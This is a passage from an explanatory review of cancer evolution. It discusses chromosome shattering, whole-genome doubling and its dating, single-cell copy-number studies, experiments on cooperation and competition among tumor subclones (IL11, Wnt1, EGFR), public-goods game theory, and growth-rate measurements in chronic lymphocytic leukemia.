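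The figure also depends on where researchers set the cutoff. Cortés-Ciriano and colleagues required at least seven adjacent segments alternating between two copy numbers for a clear case, and four to six for a less certain one. *The landscape of chromothripsis across adult cancer types*, also from 2020, reports chromothripsis in 49% of 634 tumors.

Stephens and colleagues expected most cells with a shattered chromosome to die or to gain more harmful changes than useful ones. But a single shattering can occasionally supply several drivers. In one chordoma, a cancer of the spine, it apparently damaged *CDKN2A*, *WRN* and *FBXW7*, three genes that normally help prevent cancer. In a lung cancer cell line, 15 fragments apparently joined into a small separate chromosome that carried the growth gene *MYC*.

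However, in a survey of many tumors, Cortés-Ciriano and colleagues attributed only about 2% of the losses of such protective genes to chromothripsis. Some of the shattered chromosomes they found may be passengers, which don't help the tumor grow.

### Chains of exchanges between chromosomes

In 2013 Sylvan Baca, Levi Garraway and colleagues described another kind of sudden rearrangement in 57 prostate cancers, which they called chromoplexy. Several chromosomes break at about the same time, and their broken ends join in a chain. For example, part of chromosome 1 joins chromosome 2, part of chromosome 2 joins chromosome 3, and part of chromosome 3 joins chromosome 1. The matching ends suggest a single event, because if the breaks had happened at separate times, the cell would normally have repaired the first before the last occurred.

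According to *Chromoanagenesis*, a review of such events, the chains contained from three to more than 40 rearrangements and involved up to seven chromosomes. The cells lost little DNA, so a search based on copy number would miss most chains.

Chromoplexy can also damage several cancer genes at once, but the prostate study did not suggest that one event could cause the whole disease. According to *TP53 structural variants in metastatic prostatic carcinoma*, Baca's team proposed that deletion of *NKX3-1* or *FOXP1* and fusion of two other genes came first, followed by damage to *CDKN1B* or *TP53*, and then loss of *PTEN*. *Chromoplexy*, a 2025 review, suggests that tumors may evolve through successive rounds of these events. Such a tumor would still progress in stages, as in Nowell's theory, but one stage could involve many changes.

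### Whole-genome doubling

A cell can also double all its chromosomes in one event. *Aneuploidy and complex genomic rearrangements in cancer evolution* explains several ways this can happen. The cell may copy and separate its chromosomes but fail to split in two, which leaves one cell with two nuclei. It may also stall partway through division and exit without finishing, or two cells may fuse. If the resulting cell then divides normally, its descendants have four copies of each chromosome instead of two.

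In 2018 Craig Bielski, Barry Taylor and colleagues found whole-genome doubling in nearly 30% of tumors from 9,692 patients with advanced cancer. A 2026 review by Lee, Lim and Bhin, *Translating whole‐genome doubling into precision medicine in cancer*, gives a range of about 30% to 40% for human cancers. The frequency varies widely by cancer type and reached 77% in the TRACERx lung tumors described earlier.

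A doubling also copies the mutations already present, so researchers can estimate when it happened from how many copies carry each mutation. Mutations from before the doubling are on two of the four copies, and later ones are usually on only one.

Let T be the time of the doubling on a scale from 0, the fertilized egg, to 1, the most recent common ancestor of the cancer cells. If each chromosome copy gains mutations at a constant rate, the number of mutations from before the doubling is proportional to 2T, because the cell had two copies. The number from after it is proportional to 4(1 − T), because the cell had four. If n₂ mutations are on two copies and n₁ are on one,

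T = 2n₂ / (2n₂ + n₁)

With 600 mutations on two copies and 400 on one, T is 1,200/1,600, or 0.75, so the doubling happened three-quarters of the way through this period. But if mutations arrived twice as fast after the doubling, the 400 later mutations took half as long to accumulate, and the correct value is 0.86.

Gene loss can also help establish the order of events. *Integrative genomic and transcriptomic analysis of leiomyosarcoma* reports genome doubling in 27 of 49 cancers of smooth muscle. In most of the tumors, whether doubled or not, every remaining copy of *TP53* and *RB1* was mutated. The simplest explanation is that each cancer lost its normal copies before any doubling, since afterward the cell would have had to lose two normal copies of each gene instead of one. In one patient, the primary tumor had lost its normal copies but had not doubled its genome, while the metastasis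 had done both.

Cortés-Ciriano and colleagues used similar reasoning to determine whether chromothripsis came before or after genome doubling. If one of two copies of a chromosome shatters and the genome then doubles, the copy number alternates between two and four. If one of four copies shatters after the doubling, it alternates between three and four. Chromothripsis came after doubling in 74% of the 194 cases that the team could order. Chromosomes can therefore shatter late in a tumor's history, after another large and sudden change.

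### Spare copies and further change

A doubled genome protects a lineage from some harmful losses. If a cell has lost one of its two copies of an essential gene, a mutation that disables the remaining copy will kill it. If the genome doubles before that mutation occurs, the cell will have two working copies and can survive losing one.

In 2020 Saioa López, Nicholas McGranahan and colleagues simulated this process and found that selection favored doubled cells if harmful changes occurred often enough. In tumor data, they found signs that selection had removed cells that lost both copies of essential genes before a doubling, but not after one. Doubling might therefore help explain how some tumors tolerate the load of harmful passengers described earlier, although it cannot replace a gene that the cell has already lost completely.

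The benefit of genome doubling depends on what makes an abnormal cell unfit. In *Quantifying chromosomal instability from intratumoral karyotype diversity using agent-based modeling*, doubling reduced the harm from chromosome errors when a cell's fitness depended on how far its chromosome numbers were from normal. When fitness depended on which cancer-related genes the chromosomes carried, doubling gave unstable tumors no advantage.

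Doubling also makes further changes more likely. In *A balancing act*, Prasad and Ben-David (2023) report that doubled cells make more chromosome errors and tolerate them better. *ALFA-K* reports that doubled populations from two laboratory cell lineages without working *TP53* accumulated more chromosome changes. It also estimates that further changes would typically harm them less. A sudden doubling may therefore be followed by a long period of faster change, rather than the relative stability that punctuated evolution implies.

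### When tumors gained their chromosomes

*The evolutionary history of 2,658 cancers* (Gerstung et al., 2020) applied this kind of dating to 2,116 samples with suitable chromosome gains. In glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer, 90% of tumors had an extra copy of chromosome 7, 19 or 20, and these gains occurred in the first tenth of the timescale. Typically, fewer than three of about 600 mutations on chromosome 7 had arisen before the cell gained the extra copy. The researchers used estimates of the mutation rate to calculate that the gain happened within the first 6 to 39 cell divisions, perhaps before birth. If so, a cell lineage can carry a major chromosome change for decades before it becomes a cancer.

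The study also found that separate chromosomes often appeared to have been gained together. Such joint gains are expected after a genome doubling, but they also occurred in 57% of the 815 nearly diploid tumors with enough data, 61% more often than chance would predict. Direct rearrangements between chromosomes linked only 6% of the gained segments, so a shared shattering event probably does not explain most of these gains. Gerstung and colleagues suggest that the cells distributed several chromosomes incorrectly in the same division.

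However, when a cell had gained two extra copies of the same segment, the second came noticeably later than the first about 85% of the time. Many tumors may therefore have gone through a few bursts rather than one.

### Copy number in single cells

Bulk samples provide good estimates of when shared gains occurred, but they can't reveal a change in one cell among millions. To find such changes, researchers isolate individual cells or nuclei, copy each one's DNA many times and sequence it. *Sweepstake evolution revealed by population-genetic analysis of copy-number alterations in single genomes* explains that a region with more copies produces more sequencing reads. For example, a region with three copies should produce 1.5 times as many reads as a region with two. The copying step amplifies some stretches of DNA more than others, so the method is more reliable for large gains and losses than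 for small ones.

In 2011 Nicholas Navin and colleagues used this method on two triple-negative breast cancers, which lack the three receptors that doctors commonly use to choose treatment. *Single-cell sequencing and tumorigenesis* reports that one tumor consisted of cells from a single expansion, while the other had several distinct subpopulations. Navin's team found few cells with an intermediate number of changes and concluded that copy-number changes had arisen in bursts, each followed by the expansion of a stable clone.

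In 2016 Ruli Gao, Navin and colleagues extended the work to 1,000 cells from 12 patients with triple-negative breast cancer. Each tumor had one to three main subpopulations, and those in the same tumor shared many copy-number changes. The team proposed that most copy-number changes arose in an early burst, after which copy number stayed largely stable. But with only about 83 cells per tumor on average, the study could have missed many rare subclones.

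In 2021, Darlan Minussi, Navin and colleagues used a more sensitive method to sequence more than 16,000 cells from eight triple-negative breast cancers and four cell lines. They again found signs of an early period of instability, but copy number kept changing as the tumors grew. When the researchers grew new populations from single cells in the laboratory, the descendants soon differed from one another. *Natural History of Germline BRCA1 Mutated and BRCA Wild-type Triple-negative Breast Cancer* describes the revised model, in which *TP53* mutations occur early, a short period of instability produces many subclones, and these subclones continue to diverge. Copy number probably appeared stable in the earlier study partly because its samples were smaller and its measurements less precise.

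The rate of later change varies between tumors. *The Subclonal Architecture of Metastatic Breast Cancer* compares samples taken before and after patients died. Copy number was relatively stable in three of the four cancers. In the fourth, the earlier samples were diploid, but some of the autopsy samples had three or four sets of chromosomes.

Even genome doubling can continue within a tumor. In 2025 Andrew McPherson, Sohrab Shah and colleagues published an analysis of more than 30,000 single cancer cells from 41 patients with ovarian cancer. In nearly all the patients, they found some cells that had doubled their genomes more recently than the rest. In some tumors, genome doubling happened early and the cells then diversified. In others, it happened separately in several subclones or only in small groups of cells. Bulk sequencing would usually classify a tumor as not doubled if only small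 groups of its cells had doubled genomes. *A tumor profiling resource for ovarian cancer* gives the frequency of genome doubling in this cancer as about 38%, but such figures mainly reflect doublings shared by many of a tumor's cells.

### Bursts or missing intermediates

A gradual history can look like a burst, because completed sweeps remove the intermediate cells. If a lineage gains 20 chromosome changes over 20 years and a sweep follows each one, every cancer cell at diagnosis will have all 20, just as it might if they had all arisen in a single cell division. A few intermediates might survive, but a random sample of 83 cells has a 92% chance of missing a lineage that makes up one cell in a thousand.

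This is a serious objection to the single-cell evidence for bursts, which relied heavily on the lack of intermediate cells. It is much less of a problem for chromothripsis, because Stephens and colleagues didn't need to find intermediate cells. They based their argument on how the pieces of a chromosome fit together and which inherited versions remained. The objection also doesn't apply well to genome doubling, which explains many simultaneous gains with one familiar error in cell division.

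Simultaneous gains of separate chromosomes are less certain. Gerstung and colleagues dated these gains by counting mutations, which does not require surviving intermediates, but the dates are imprecise. If the timescale covers 40 years and each date could be off by 5%, or two years, in either direction, two gains with the same estimated date could be up to four years apart. A tumor lineage could go through many divisions and more than one selective sweep in that time.

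Gerstung and colleagues also mention that selection against individual chromosome gains might make the gains appear synchronized. An extra copy of one chromosome might harm a cell, while a particular combination of extra chromosomes helps it. Lineages that gained the chromosomes one at a time would tend to die out, and those that gained them together would survive. The bursts would be real, but the surviving tumors would make gradual change look rarer than it is. *Decoding human cancer with whole genome sequencing* similarly warns that competition between clones and attacks by the immune system can distort a reconstructed timeline.

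### Selection after a burst

A sudden origin leaves open whether a tumor's subclones later differ in fitness. The founder's descendants could diversify neutrally, as in the Big Bang model, or gain new drivers and compete. A burst may give cells an advantage only after later changes. In the chordoma, chromothripsis had apparently removed one copy of *CDKN2A*, but the cancer lost the other copy in a separate deletion. Cells in the lung cancer cell line with the extra *MYC* chromosome had accumulated 50 to 200 copies of its segments. Stephens and colleagues attributed this to selection, after the burst, for cells with more copies.

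Selection may continue even when copy number is stable. The woman with leukemia relapsed after treatment, and a sample taken 31 months after the first had all the original rearrangements and no new ones. But the researchers compared only large-scale damage, so a subclone with a useful point mutation could have expanded unnoticed. Single-cell studies of breast cancer make this plausible. *Single-cell sequencing and tumorigenesis* describes two tumors in which the cells shared most of their copy-number changes but had gained point mutations gradually, and no two cells were genetically identical.

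Selection might even explain the stability. If cells keep making chromosome errors but most of the altered cells die, the main copy-number profile will change little. To tell this apart from a low error rate, researchers would need to measure how often new errors occur as well as how many persist.

In kidney cancer, slow competition between cells can follow a sudden change. Many clear cell tumors have lost one copy of the short arm of chromosome 3 and gained part of chromosome 5. Gerstung and colleagues note that this often happens in adolescence, through a single rearrangement that joins the two chromosomes. Cortés-Ciriano and colleagues found that chromothripsis in kidney cancer is especially common on these chromosomes. The lost arm contains *VHL*, *PBRM1*, *BAP1* and *SETD2*, so the cell's descendants need only one more mutation to disable any one of these genes completely. Gerlinger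 and colleagues sampled tumors decades later in life and found that different mutations had disabled *SETD2* in separate branches.

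## Experiments that mix subclones: cooperation and interference

Gerlinger and colleagues found lineages with different *SETD2* mutations in the same kidney tumor, but they could not determine from sequencing whether one lineage affected another's growth. Researchers measure such effects by making subclones with known differences, mixing them in known proportions and comparing the mixture with each subclone alone. These experiments can test for the interactions that Heppner and Miller described in 1983.

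A mutation has a cell-autonomous effect if it changes only the cells that carry it, and a non-cell-autonomous effect if it also changes other cells, for example because the mutant cells release a protein that makes their neighbors divide.

### Eighteen versions of one breast cancer

In *Non-cell autonomous tumor-growth driving supports sub-clonal heterogeneity* (2014), Marusyk, Tabassum and colleagues used a human breast cancer cell line whose tumors nearly stop growing in mice once they are 2 to 5 mm wide. Most of the cells keep dividing, but cells die about as fast as new ones form. The team chose this line because crowding makes differences in fitness easier to detect, and because anything that restarts growth is easier to detect in a tumor that has nearly stopped growing.

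The researchers used viruses to make 18 sub-lines. Sixteen each overproduced a different secreted protein that earlier work had linked to cancer progression, and two carried harmless marker genes as controls. They started each tumor by injecting a million cells into a mouse with a severely weakened immune system. For some tumors, about one in 18 of the injected cells came from a single sub-line and the rest were unmodified parental cells. Other tumors began with equal numbers of all 18 sub-lines.

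When a single sub-line competed with parental cells, tumors grew faster only if the sub-line made the protein IL11 or CCL5. The sub-line that expanded the most relative to parental cells, which made LOXL3, did not speed up tumor growth.

| Protein made by the sub-line | Change in the sub-line's share of the tumor | Did the tumor grow faster? | Cells responsible for the extra growth |
|---|---|---|---|
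| IL11 | about 4-fold | yes | IL11 cells and parental cells |
| CCL5 | about 8-fold | yes | CCL5 cells only |
| LOXL3 | about 10-fold | no | none |

IL11 was therefore the only protein with a non-cell-autonomous effect on growth. The proportion of IL11 cells rose fourfold, from one in 18 to about 22%. But they remained a minority, and the parental cells also multiplied faster than they did without IL11.

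The mixture of all 18 sub-lines grew faster too. When the researchers left out the IL11 cells and doubled the number of control cells to keep the other proportions the same, the extra growth disappeared. They also made the IL11 sub-line four separate times and got the same result, so an accidental mutation in one batch is unlikely to explain the faster growth. Raising or lowering the amount of IL11 receptor on the cancer cells made no difference. Tumors with IL11 had more blood vessels and more connective-tissue cells, so the protein probably acted on the surrounding mouse tissue, which then supported all the cancer cells.

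The team then mixed IL11 cells with LOXL3 cells instead of parental cells. At first these tumors grew even faster. By the end, those that had started with one IL11 cell in 18 contained mostly fluid, and LOXL3 cells had displaced almost all the IL11 cells. Tumors that had started with equal numbers of both still had some IL11 cells and remained solid. The LOXL3 cells probably outcompeted the IL11 cells, which had kept the tumor supplied, and the tumor then collapsed. The researchers inferred this order of events, because they measured the proportions only at the end. A biopsy of a collapsed tumor would have missed the subclone that had driven its growth.

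Marusyk and colleagues fitted a mathematical model to the mixtures. The model fit best when IL11 cells added a constant 0.012 per day to the growth rate of every sub-line, which alone would double a tumor's size relative to one without IL11 in about 58 days. The model predicted that without IL11 the fastest sub-lines would eventually eliminate the others, but that with it the variety of sub-lines would last much longer.

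This prediction is less certain than the growth results. If every subclone grows exponentially and gets the same bonus, their proportions on any given day are the same as they would be without it. The bonus can preserve diversity only indirectly, perhaps because an expanding tumor has more room or reaches a given size sooner. In *Non-cell-autonomous effects yield lower clonal diversity in expanding tumors*, Roche, Tissot and Thomas (2017) objected that earlier models had considered only a few clones. They simulated individual cells and reached the opposite conclusion, that these effects reduce diversity.

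### A mouse tumor that needs two lineages

In Marusyk's experiments, the parental cells could form tumors without help. Cleary, Leonard and colleagues (2014) studied stronger dependence in *Tumor cell heterogeneity maintained by cooperating subclones in Wnt-driven mammary cancers*. Their mice carried an added gene that makes mammary cells produce the growth signal Wnt1. The resulting tumors contain two cell types found in normal mammary ducts, luminal cells that line the duct and basal cells that surround them. The luminal cells release Wnt1 and the basal cells respond to it.

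Researchers had assumed that both cell types came from a single founding cell. In an essay about the experiments, Cleary (2015) explains that the team tested this by checking both types for mutations in the growth gene *HRas*. In some tumors, both types had the same *HRas* mutation, as the assumption predicted. In others, only the basal cells had it, so these tumors contained at least two genetically distinct lineages.

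The team separated the two lineages of these tumors and transplanted them into the mammary tissue of normal mice. Neither lineage formed tumors alone, but an equal mixture formed them readily. The mixture also controlled for possible damage from sorting. Because the sorted cells grew well once recombined, such damage cannot explain why each lineage failed alone.

A further experiment tested whether the basal cells needed the original luminal cells or only the Wnt1 signal. The tumors carried a version of the Wnt1 gene that worked only while the mouse received the drug doxycycline. Without the drug, tumors in normal mice regressed completely. In mice whose own mammary cells made Wnt1 continuously, the tumors shrank only partly and then grew back. The regrown tumors consisted of the original basal cells and luminal cells recruited from the host. In many cases, the host cells had completely replaced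 the original luminal lineage.

Tumors without a substitute source of Wnt often relapsed as well. Cleary and colleagues report that some restored the cooperation between lineages, while others switched to a "defector strategy". A subclone that depends on a partner can therefore die out if the partner disappears, but the loss can also favor mutations that restore the missing signal or make it unnecessary.

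### A minority signal in glioblastoma

Glioblastomas often carry many copies of *EGFR*, the gene for a growth-signal receptor, and some of the cells also have a shortened, more active form of the receptor. In most tumors with both forms, the normal receptor is far more abundant, even though cells with the shortened form should take over if it gives them an advantage.

Inda, Bonavia and colleagues (2010), in *Tumor heterogeneity is an active process maintained by a mutant EGFR-induced cytokine circuit*, suspected that the mutant cells were stimulating the others. They mixed cells carrying mutant EGFR with cells carrying normal EGFR and grew tumors from the mixtures, using human glioma cells and mouse astrocytes, normal brain cells that they had altered to divide indefinitely. The mutant cells released two signaling proteins, IL-6 and LIF. These activated the protein gp130 on neighboring cells,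 which in turn activated the neighbors' normal EGFR, and the neighbors divided faster. Removing IL-6, LIF or gp130 greatly reduced the extra growth.

The removal experiments are good evidence for the signaling route because each interrupted it at a specific step, but they do not fully explain why the mutant cells stay in the minority. A signal that helps neighboring cells reduces the mutants' relative advantage, but the mutants will still take over eventually if they grow even slightly faster. A stable minority requires something more, such as an advantage that shrinks as the mutants become common.

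IL11 may act by different routes in different cancers. In *Interleukin‐11 promotes lung adenocarcinoma tumourigenesis and immune evasion* (2025), researchers engineered lung cancer cells to make either IL11 or its receptor and injected equal mixtures into mice. The mixtures grew faster than the control tumors, which suggests that the cancer cells signaled to each other directly. In the breast tumors of Marusyk's team, by contrast, changing the receptor had no effect. However, the lung experiment was designed to make direct signaling likely, because one of the two cell types had been given extra receptors.

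### Help with metastasis

None of Marusyk's tumors that combined a single sub-line with parental cells metastasized. Of 12 mice with a mixture of 18 sub-lines, seven had metastases in the lymph nodes and six on the abdominal wall. A mixture of two sub-lines, one making IL11 and one making FIGF, spread to both places in all four mice. FIGF promotes the growth of lymph vessels.

In 2019 Michalina Janiszewska, Kornelia Polyak and colleagues investigated how the IL11 and FIGF subclones promote metastasis. Dana-Farber, the cancer institute where they worked, describes tumors with 10% IL11 cells, 10% FIGF cells and 80% cells from two neutral subclones. Ombrato and Malanchi, in *The power of diversity*, give 5% for each of the active subclones. In both accounts, the active subclones remained small as the tumors grew. The metastases also contained cells that could not spread in other tumors.

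The researchers grew two tumors in each mouse to test whether cells had to be in the same tumor to benefit. One was a mixture in which doxycycline switched on IL11 and FIGF. The other, in the opposite mammary gland, was a slow-growing patient-derived tumor that did not normally spread. Metastases appeared only in mice given doxycycline, and some contained cells from the patient-derived tumor, although that tumor grew no faster. The two proteins must therefore have had effects throughout the body.

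IL11 acted on supportive cells in the lungs, which changed the behavior of neutrophils, a type of white blood cell. When the team removed neutrophils with an antibody, the mice had fewer lung metastases. FIGF probably helped by making blood and lymph vessels leaky, which let cancer cells leave the original tumor. Ombrato and Malanchi caution that all these results came from one breast cancer model.

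These results complicate the interpretation of metastases with several subclones, which Hessey and colleagues found in many lung cancer patients. A subclone found in a metastasis may have needed another subclone's help to spread, and that helper may be absent from the metastasis. *Transient commensal clonal interactions can drive tumor metastasis* describes solid metastases in the abdominal cavity that came from only one of several mixed clones. That clone needed the signaling protein AREG only temporarily, so sequencing the metastases would not have revealed the help it received.

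### The public-goods game

A secreted growth factor is a public good, a resource that benefits nearby cells whether or not they helped make it. A cell that stops making the factor saves energy and materials and can still use what its neighbors secrete. Evolutionary game theory, which studies how a trait's success depends on the traits of others, predicts when producers will survive.

Suppose that n cells share a growth factor. Each producer adds a benefit b, which the group shares equally, and pays a cost c. If k of a cell's neighbors are producers, the cell's payoff is

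(k + 1) × b/n − c if it produces, and k × b/n if it does not

A producer's payoff minus a non-producer's is b/n − c, however many neighbors produce. The producer therefore does worse whenever its cost, c, exceeds its own share of the benefit, b/n. With 20 cells, a benefit of 10 and a cost of 1, that share is only 0.5, so the producers die out, even though each cell would have a payoff of 9 if all 20 produced and 0 if none did.

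This result depends on the benefit being linear, meaning that each extra producer adds the same amount. But cells often respond to a growth factor along an S-shaped curve, so an extra producer adds a lot of benefit at intermediate concentrations and almost none at very low or very high ones.

A group of five cells is enough to show the consequence. To simplify the curve into a single step, suppose that every cell gains 10 if at least three of the five are producers and nothing otherwise, and that production costs 2. A cell's own production makes a difference only if exactly two of its four neighbors are producers. If a fraction p of the whole population are producers and the groups form at random, the probability of this is 6p²(1 − p)². Producers and non-producers do equally well when

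10 × 6p²(1 − p)² = 2

The solutions are p = 0.24 and p = 0.76. Below 24%, groups rarely have enough producers for one more to matter, and the producers die out. Between 24% and 76%, producers do better and become more common. Above 76%, most groups have enough without an extra producer, so non-producers become more common. A population that starts above 24% will settle at 76% producers. The average payoff there is about 7.5, compared with 8 in a population of only producers, so selection does not lead to the fastest-growing mixture.

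If an outside supply of the growth factor replaces one producer in each group, only two are necessary, and the stable share of producers drops to about 55%. If it replaces three, making the factor only puts a cell at a disadvantage, and the producers die out.

### Games measured in cell cultures

In 2015 Marco Archetti, Daniela Ferraro and Gerhard Christofori tested this theory with cells from mouse tumors of the insulin-producing cells of the pancreas. Some cells made insulin-like growth factor II, and others lacked a working gene for it. Growth responded nonlinearly to the amount of the factor. The two types could coexist in mixed cultures, and the outcome depended on how much serum the researchers added. Serum contains growth factors, so it acts as the outside supply in the example above.

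The experiment is evidence that producers can survive alongside free riders, even when nothing punishes the free riders or keeps them from benefiting. But in a culture dish the growth factor can spread through the liquid to all the cells, whereas in a tumor it may reach only nearby ones.

Limited spread can help producers because a cell's neighbors are often its relatives. In the linear game with a benefit of 10 and a cost of 1, producers win if the average share of producers is more than 10 percentage points higher in their own groups than in non-producers' groups. Random groups of 20 give a difference of only five points, but a subclone that grows as a patch can easily exceed 10. Marusyk and colleagues mixed their cells thoroughly before injection, and they note that a subclone that arises naturally might keep more of the benefit for itself.

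In 2019, Artem Kaznatcheev and colleagues measured the game directly instead of assuming a particular one. They labeled lung cancer cells sensitive to the drug alectinib, and resistant cells derived from them, with different fluorescent colors. They then filmed cultures with many starting proportions of the two types and calculated how each type's growth rate changed with the mixture. For example, if the sensitive cells grow at 4% per hour when rare and 2% when they make up nearly the whole culture, while the resistant cells always grow at 3%, the two types will tend toward equal numbers.

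The team repeated the measurements with alectinib, with fibroblasts (connective-tissue cells), with both, and with neither. With neither, the growth rates allowed the two types to coexist. Adding the drug or the fibroblasts changed the game to one in which the resistant cells grew faster at every proportion. The relative fitness of the two subclones therefore depended on both their mixture and the normal cells around them. These measurements covered short-term growth in a dish, so the predicted long-term proportions are an extrapolation.

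### Watching lineages interfere

The theory of clonal interference predicts that fit subclones will limit one another's expansion when they arise together. Marusyk and colleagues tested this by comparing how much each sub-line expanded in competition with parental cells and in the 18-way mixture. Most expanded much less in the mixture, even when the researchers left out IL11 so that the tumor stayed small.

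Part of this difference is arithmetic. If 18 sub-lines start with equal shares, they cannot all increase their shares 10-fold, or even twofold, because the shares must add up to 100%. The comparison does show that a sub-line able to spread through parental cells can stall when its rivals are also fit, but it does not show that the rivals directly slowed its cell division.

Even clones from the same cell line can interfere with each other. *The role of clonal communication and heterogeneity in breast cancer* describes three clones that researchers marked with different colors. Each could form a tumor alone, but tumors grown from an equal mixture contained very few cells of one clone. That clone's growth alone did not predict how poorly it would do in the mixture.

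Barcoding lets researchers follow many more lineages. They insert a different short DNA sequence into each cell, let the population grow, and count the sequences at several times. In 2015 Sasha Levy, Gavin Sherlock and colleagues followed about 500,000 yeast lineages this way. Lineages with slightly helpful mutations spread first, and they did so in much the same way when the experiment was repeated. Rarer lineages with more helpful mutations then overtook them. Ordinary sequencing would have missed most of this competition because most of the lineages never became common.

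In 2014, Shaina Porter, Matthew Porteus and colleagues used barcodes to follow tens of thousands of cells from common human cell lines. The proportions of the lineages kept changing even under good growing conditions. When the researchers started a culture from a single cell, the changes were smaller but continued. Much of the competition must therefore have come from differences already present in the original culture. Drift also contributes in such experiments, because researchers discard most of the cells each time they transfer a culture. If the same barcodes rise in several parallel cultures, selection is a much better explanation than drift.

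Researchers cannot add barcodes to a patient's tumor before it grows, but they can make its subclones compete afterward. In 2021 Sohrab Salehi, Samuel Aparicio and colleagues reported on about 42,000 single-cell genomes from breast cells and from patients' triple-negative breast cancers grown in mice over several years. They estimated each subclone's fitness from its changes in frequency, then mixed subclones to test the estimates, which correctly predicted the outcome in the cancers. This is stronger evidence of selection than a single set of mutation frequencies, because researchers could not predict which subclone would win a new competition if the earlier changes were due to drift.

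### Mutant clones in normal tissue

Tumor cells also compete with the tissue around them. Mutant clones gradually spread through the lining of the esophagus as people age, and many carry *NOTCH1* mutations. In 2020 Bartomeu Colom, Philip Jones and colleagues reported how such clones compete in mice given a cancer-causing chemical. A mutant clone expanded quickly when it bordered normal cells. When it met another mutant of similar fitness, its cells went back to dividing and being lost at about the same rate. A mutation can therefore strongly drive a clone's growth at first but have almost no effect once equally fit neighbors surround the clone.

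In a 2021 study, the team followed microscopic tumors in the esophagus of mice treated with the same kind of chemical. Most of the tumors soon disappeared. The researchers found no sign that the tumor cells were dying, dividing more slowly or being attacked by the immune system. They proposed that mutant clones in the neighboring tissue were pushing the tumors out of the lining.

The researchers tested this explanation by changing how strongly the clones competed. More of the early tumors disappeared when they genetically engineered highly competitive clones in the surrounding tissue, and fewer disappeared when they gave the mice a drug that reduced the differences in competitiveness. Together, these results are much better evidence for the explanation than the disappearance alone, which could have had many causes.

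A young tumor's survival thus depends partly on mutations in cells outside it. Tumors that survive may already have been selected for fitness, even if their later growth looks neutral. However, cells in the thin lining of the esophagus compete for places in a single layer, and a tumor that has grown into a thick mass is harder to dislodge.

### Cooperation or a useful by-product

Cancer researchers often use "cooperation" for any case in which one subclone helps another, but evolutionary biologists usually reserve the term for traits that selection favored at least partly because they help others. *The paradox of cooperation among selfish cancer cells*, a 2023 review, acknowledges that some reported examples may not fit the narrower definition. For example, a protein that a cell releases for its own benefit may happen to help a neighbor, but that help is a by-product and not cooperation in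 the narrower sense.

In several experiments, cooperation between subclones looks like a by-product. *Strength through diversity*, a 2025 review, describes fruit flies in which cells with a mutation in the gene *scribbled* made neighboring cells with a *Ras* mutation multiply. Tissue damage had the same effect. The *Ras* cells were apparently responding to a signal that normally accompanies injury, so the two lineages need not have evolved to help each other.

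*Synergistic inter-clonal cooperation involving crosstalk, co-option and co-dependency can enhance the invasiveness* reports that even cell lines from different cancers can make one another more invasive. Selection could not have shaped this interaction, because the cells had never shared a tumor. It also could not have shaped the interaction in Janiszewska's mice, where the patient's cells spread with help from a different tumor.

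The mouse mammary tumors are harder to classify. Researchers gave the mice the Wnt1 gene, so the luminal cells did not evolve to supply the signal, and basal cells with an *HRas* mutation may just have benefited from it. The tumors that restored cooperation after losing Wnt1 come closer to the narrower definition, because selection may have favored cells that supplied the signal their partners needed. To confirm this, researchers would have to show that making Wnt reduced the new producers' own fitness, and that these cells gained from their partners' survival rather than directly from their own Wnt.

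Help that is a by-product can continue indefinitely, because providing it does not reduce the producer's fitness and so gives non-producers no advantage. Help that does reduce the producer's fitness is vulnerable to free riders unless the benefit follows an S-shaped curve or goes mostly to the producer's relatives.

### From engineered mixtures to patients' tumors

These mixtures differ from a patient's tumor mainly in how many cells each subclone starts with. Marusyk's IL11 cells made up one-eighteenth of a million cells, or more than 55,000, so they produced a substantial amount of the protein from the first day. A natural subclone starts as one cell, and an experiment that starts with thousands of producers skips the stage when they are rare. In the example with five-cell groups, producers died out whenever they made up less than 24% of a well-mixed population. A mutation that provides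 a public good might therefore spread only if it also helps its own cell directly, if the cell's descendants stay close together, or if it becomes common by drift.

The engineered cells also made their proteins from an extra gene that a virus had inserted, so the amounts may differ from those in patients, although Marusyk and colleagues chose proteins that breast cancers had been reported to make in large quantities. Their mice lacked the T cells that might have attacked some subclones in a patient, and the human cells' proteins acted on mouse tissue. The Wnt1 mice had working immune systems and tumors that arose on their own, but mutations that activate Wnt signaling are uncommon in human breast cancer.

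Some indirect evidence comes from patients. Ombrato and Malanchi note that breast cancer metastases with high IL11 activity also had more of the gene activity that Janiszewska's team saw in neutrophils and supportive cells. This fits the proposed mechanism, but a growing metastasis might cause both. Cleary wrote in 2015 that the role of cooperation between subclones in human breast cancer was unknown.

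Competition has better support than cooperation in human material, because Salehi and colleagues separated subclones that had evolved in patients' tumors and correctly predicted which would outgrow the others when mixed again. To test cooperation in a similar way, researchers could remove one naturally occurring subclone from the mixture and measure whether the others grew more slowly.

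## Tumors followed over time and under treatment

Researchers can also observe how subclones compete inside a patient by sampling the same cancer repeatedly. With two samples, they can measure how fast a subclone grew between them, rather than having to infer its past growth from a single sample.

Chance has little effect on these measurements once a subclone is large. In a subclone of a billion cells with ten billion divisions and deaths over a year, chance will typically change the size by about 100,000 cells, or 0.01%. A subclone that doubles while its neighbors shrink must therefore have been fitter in those surroundings, although the cause may be its location or an inherited change in gene activity rather than a mutation.

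### Growth rates in chronic lymphocytic leukemia

Chronic lymphocytic leukemia (CLL) is well suited to such measurements. Its cells circulate in the blood, which is easy to sample, and doctors often monitor patients for years before treating them. *Clonal evolution in patients with chronic lymphocytic leukaemia developing resistance* explains the calculation. Researchers multiply a subclone's cancer cell fraction by the number of leukemia cells in the blood, which they estimate from a cell count and a blood volume of five liters. If the subclone has N₁ cells in one sample and N₂ cells in another taken t years later, its yearly growth rate is

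ln(N₂/N₁) / t

For example, a patient has 100 billion leukemia cells in the blood, and 10% of them belong to a subclone. Two years later the total has doubled and the subclone's share is 30%. The subclone has grown from 10 billion cells to 60 billion, a rate of 0.90 per year, while the other leukemia cells have grown from 90 billion to 140 billion, a rate of 0.22 per year.

The total cell count is needed to tell whether a subclone grew or shrank. If a drug had instead reduced the leukemia to 20 billion cells, a subclone whose share rose to 30% would have shrunk to 6 billion. Blood counts can also be misleading, because many leukemia cells live in the lymph nodes. Ibrutinib, a common CLL drug, drives cells out of the nodes and into the blood, so the count can rise at first even though the leukemia is not growing.

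*Inferring parameters of cancer evolution in chronic lymphocytic leukemia* describes an untreated patient whose original clone grew at an estimated 0.28 per year. A subclone with a *KRAS* mutation grew at an estimated 0.67 per year, and the uncertainty ranges of the two estimates do not overlap. Another subclone shrank at 0.40 per year. A single sample could have revealed both subclones, but not that one was growing and the other shrinking. The shrinking subclone must once have grown, so a rate measured now may not apply to the past.

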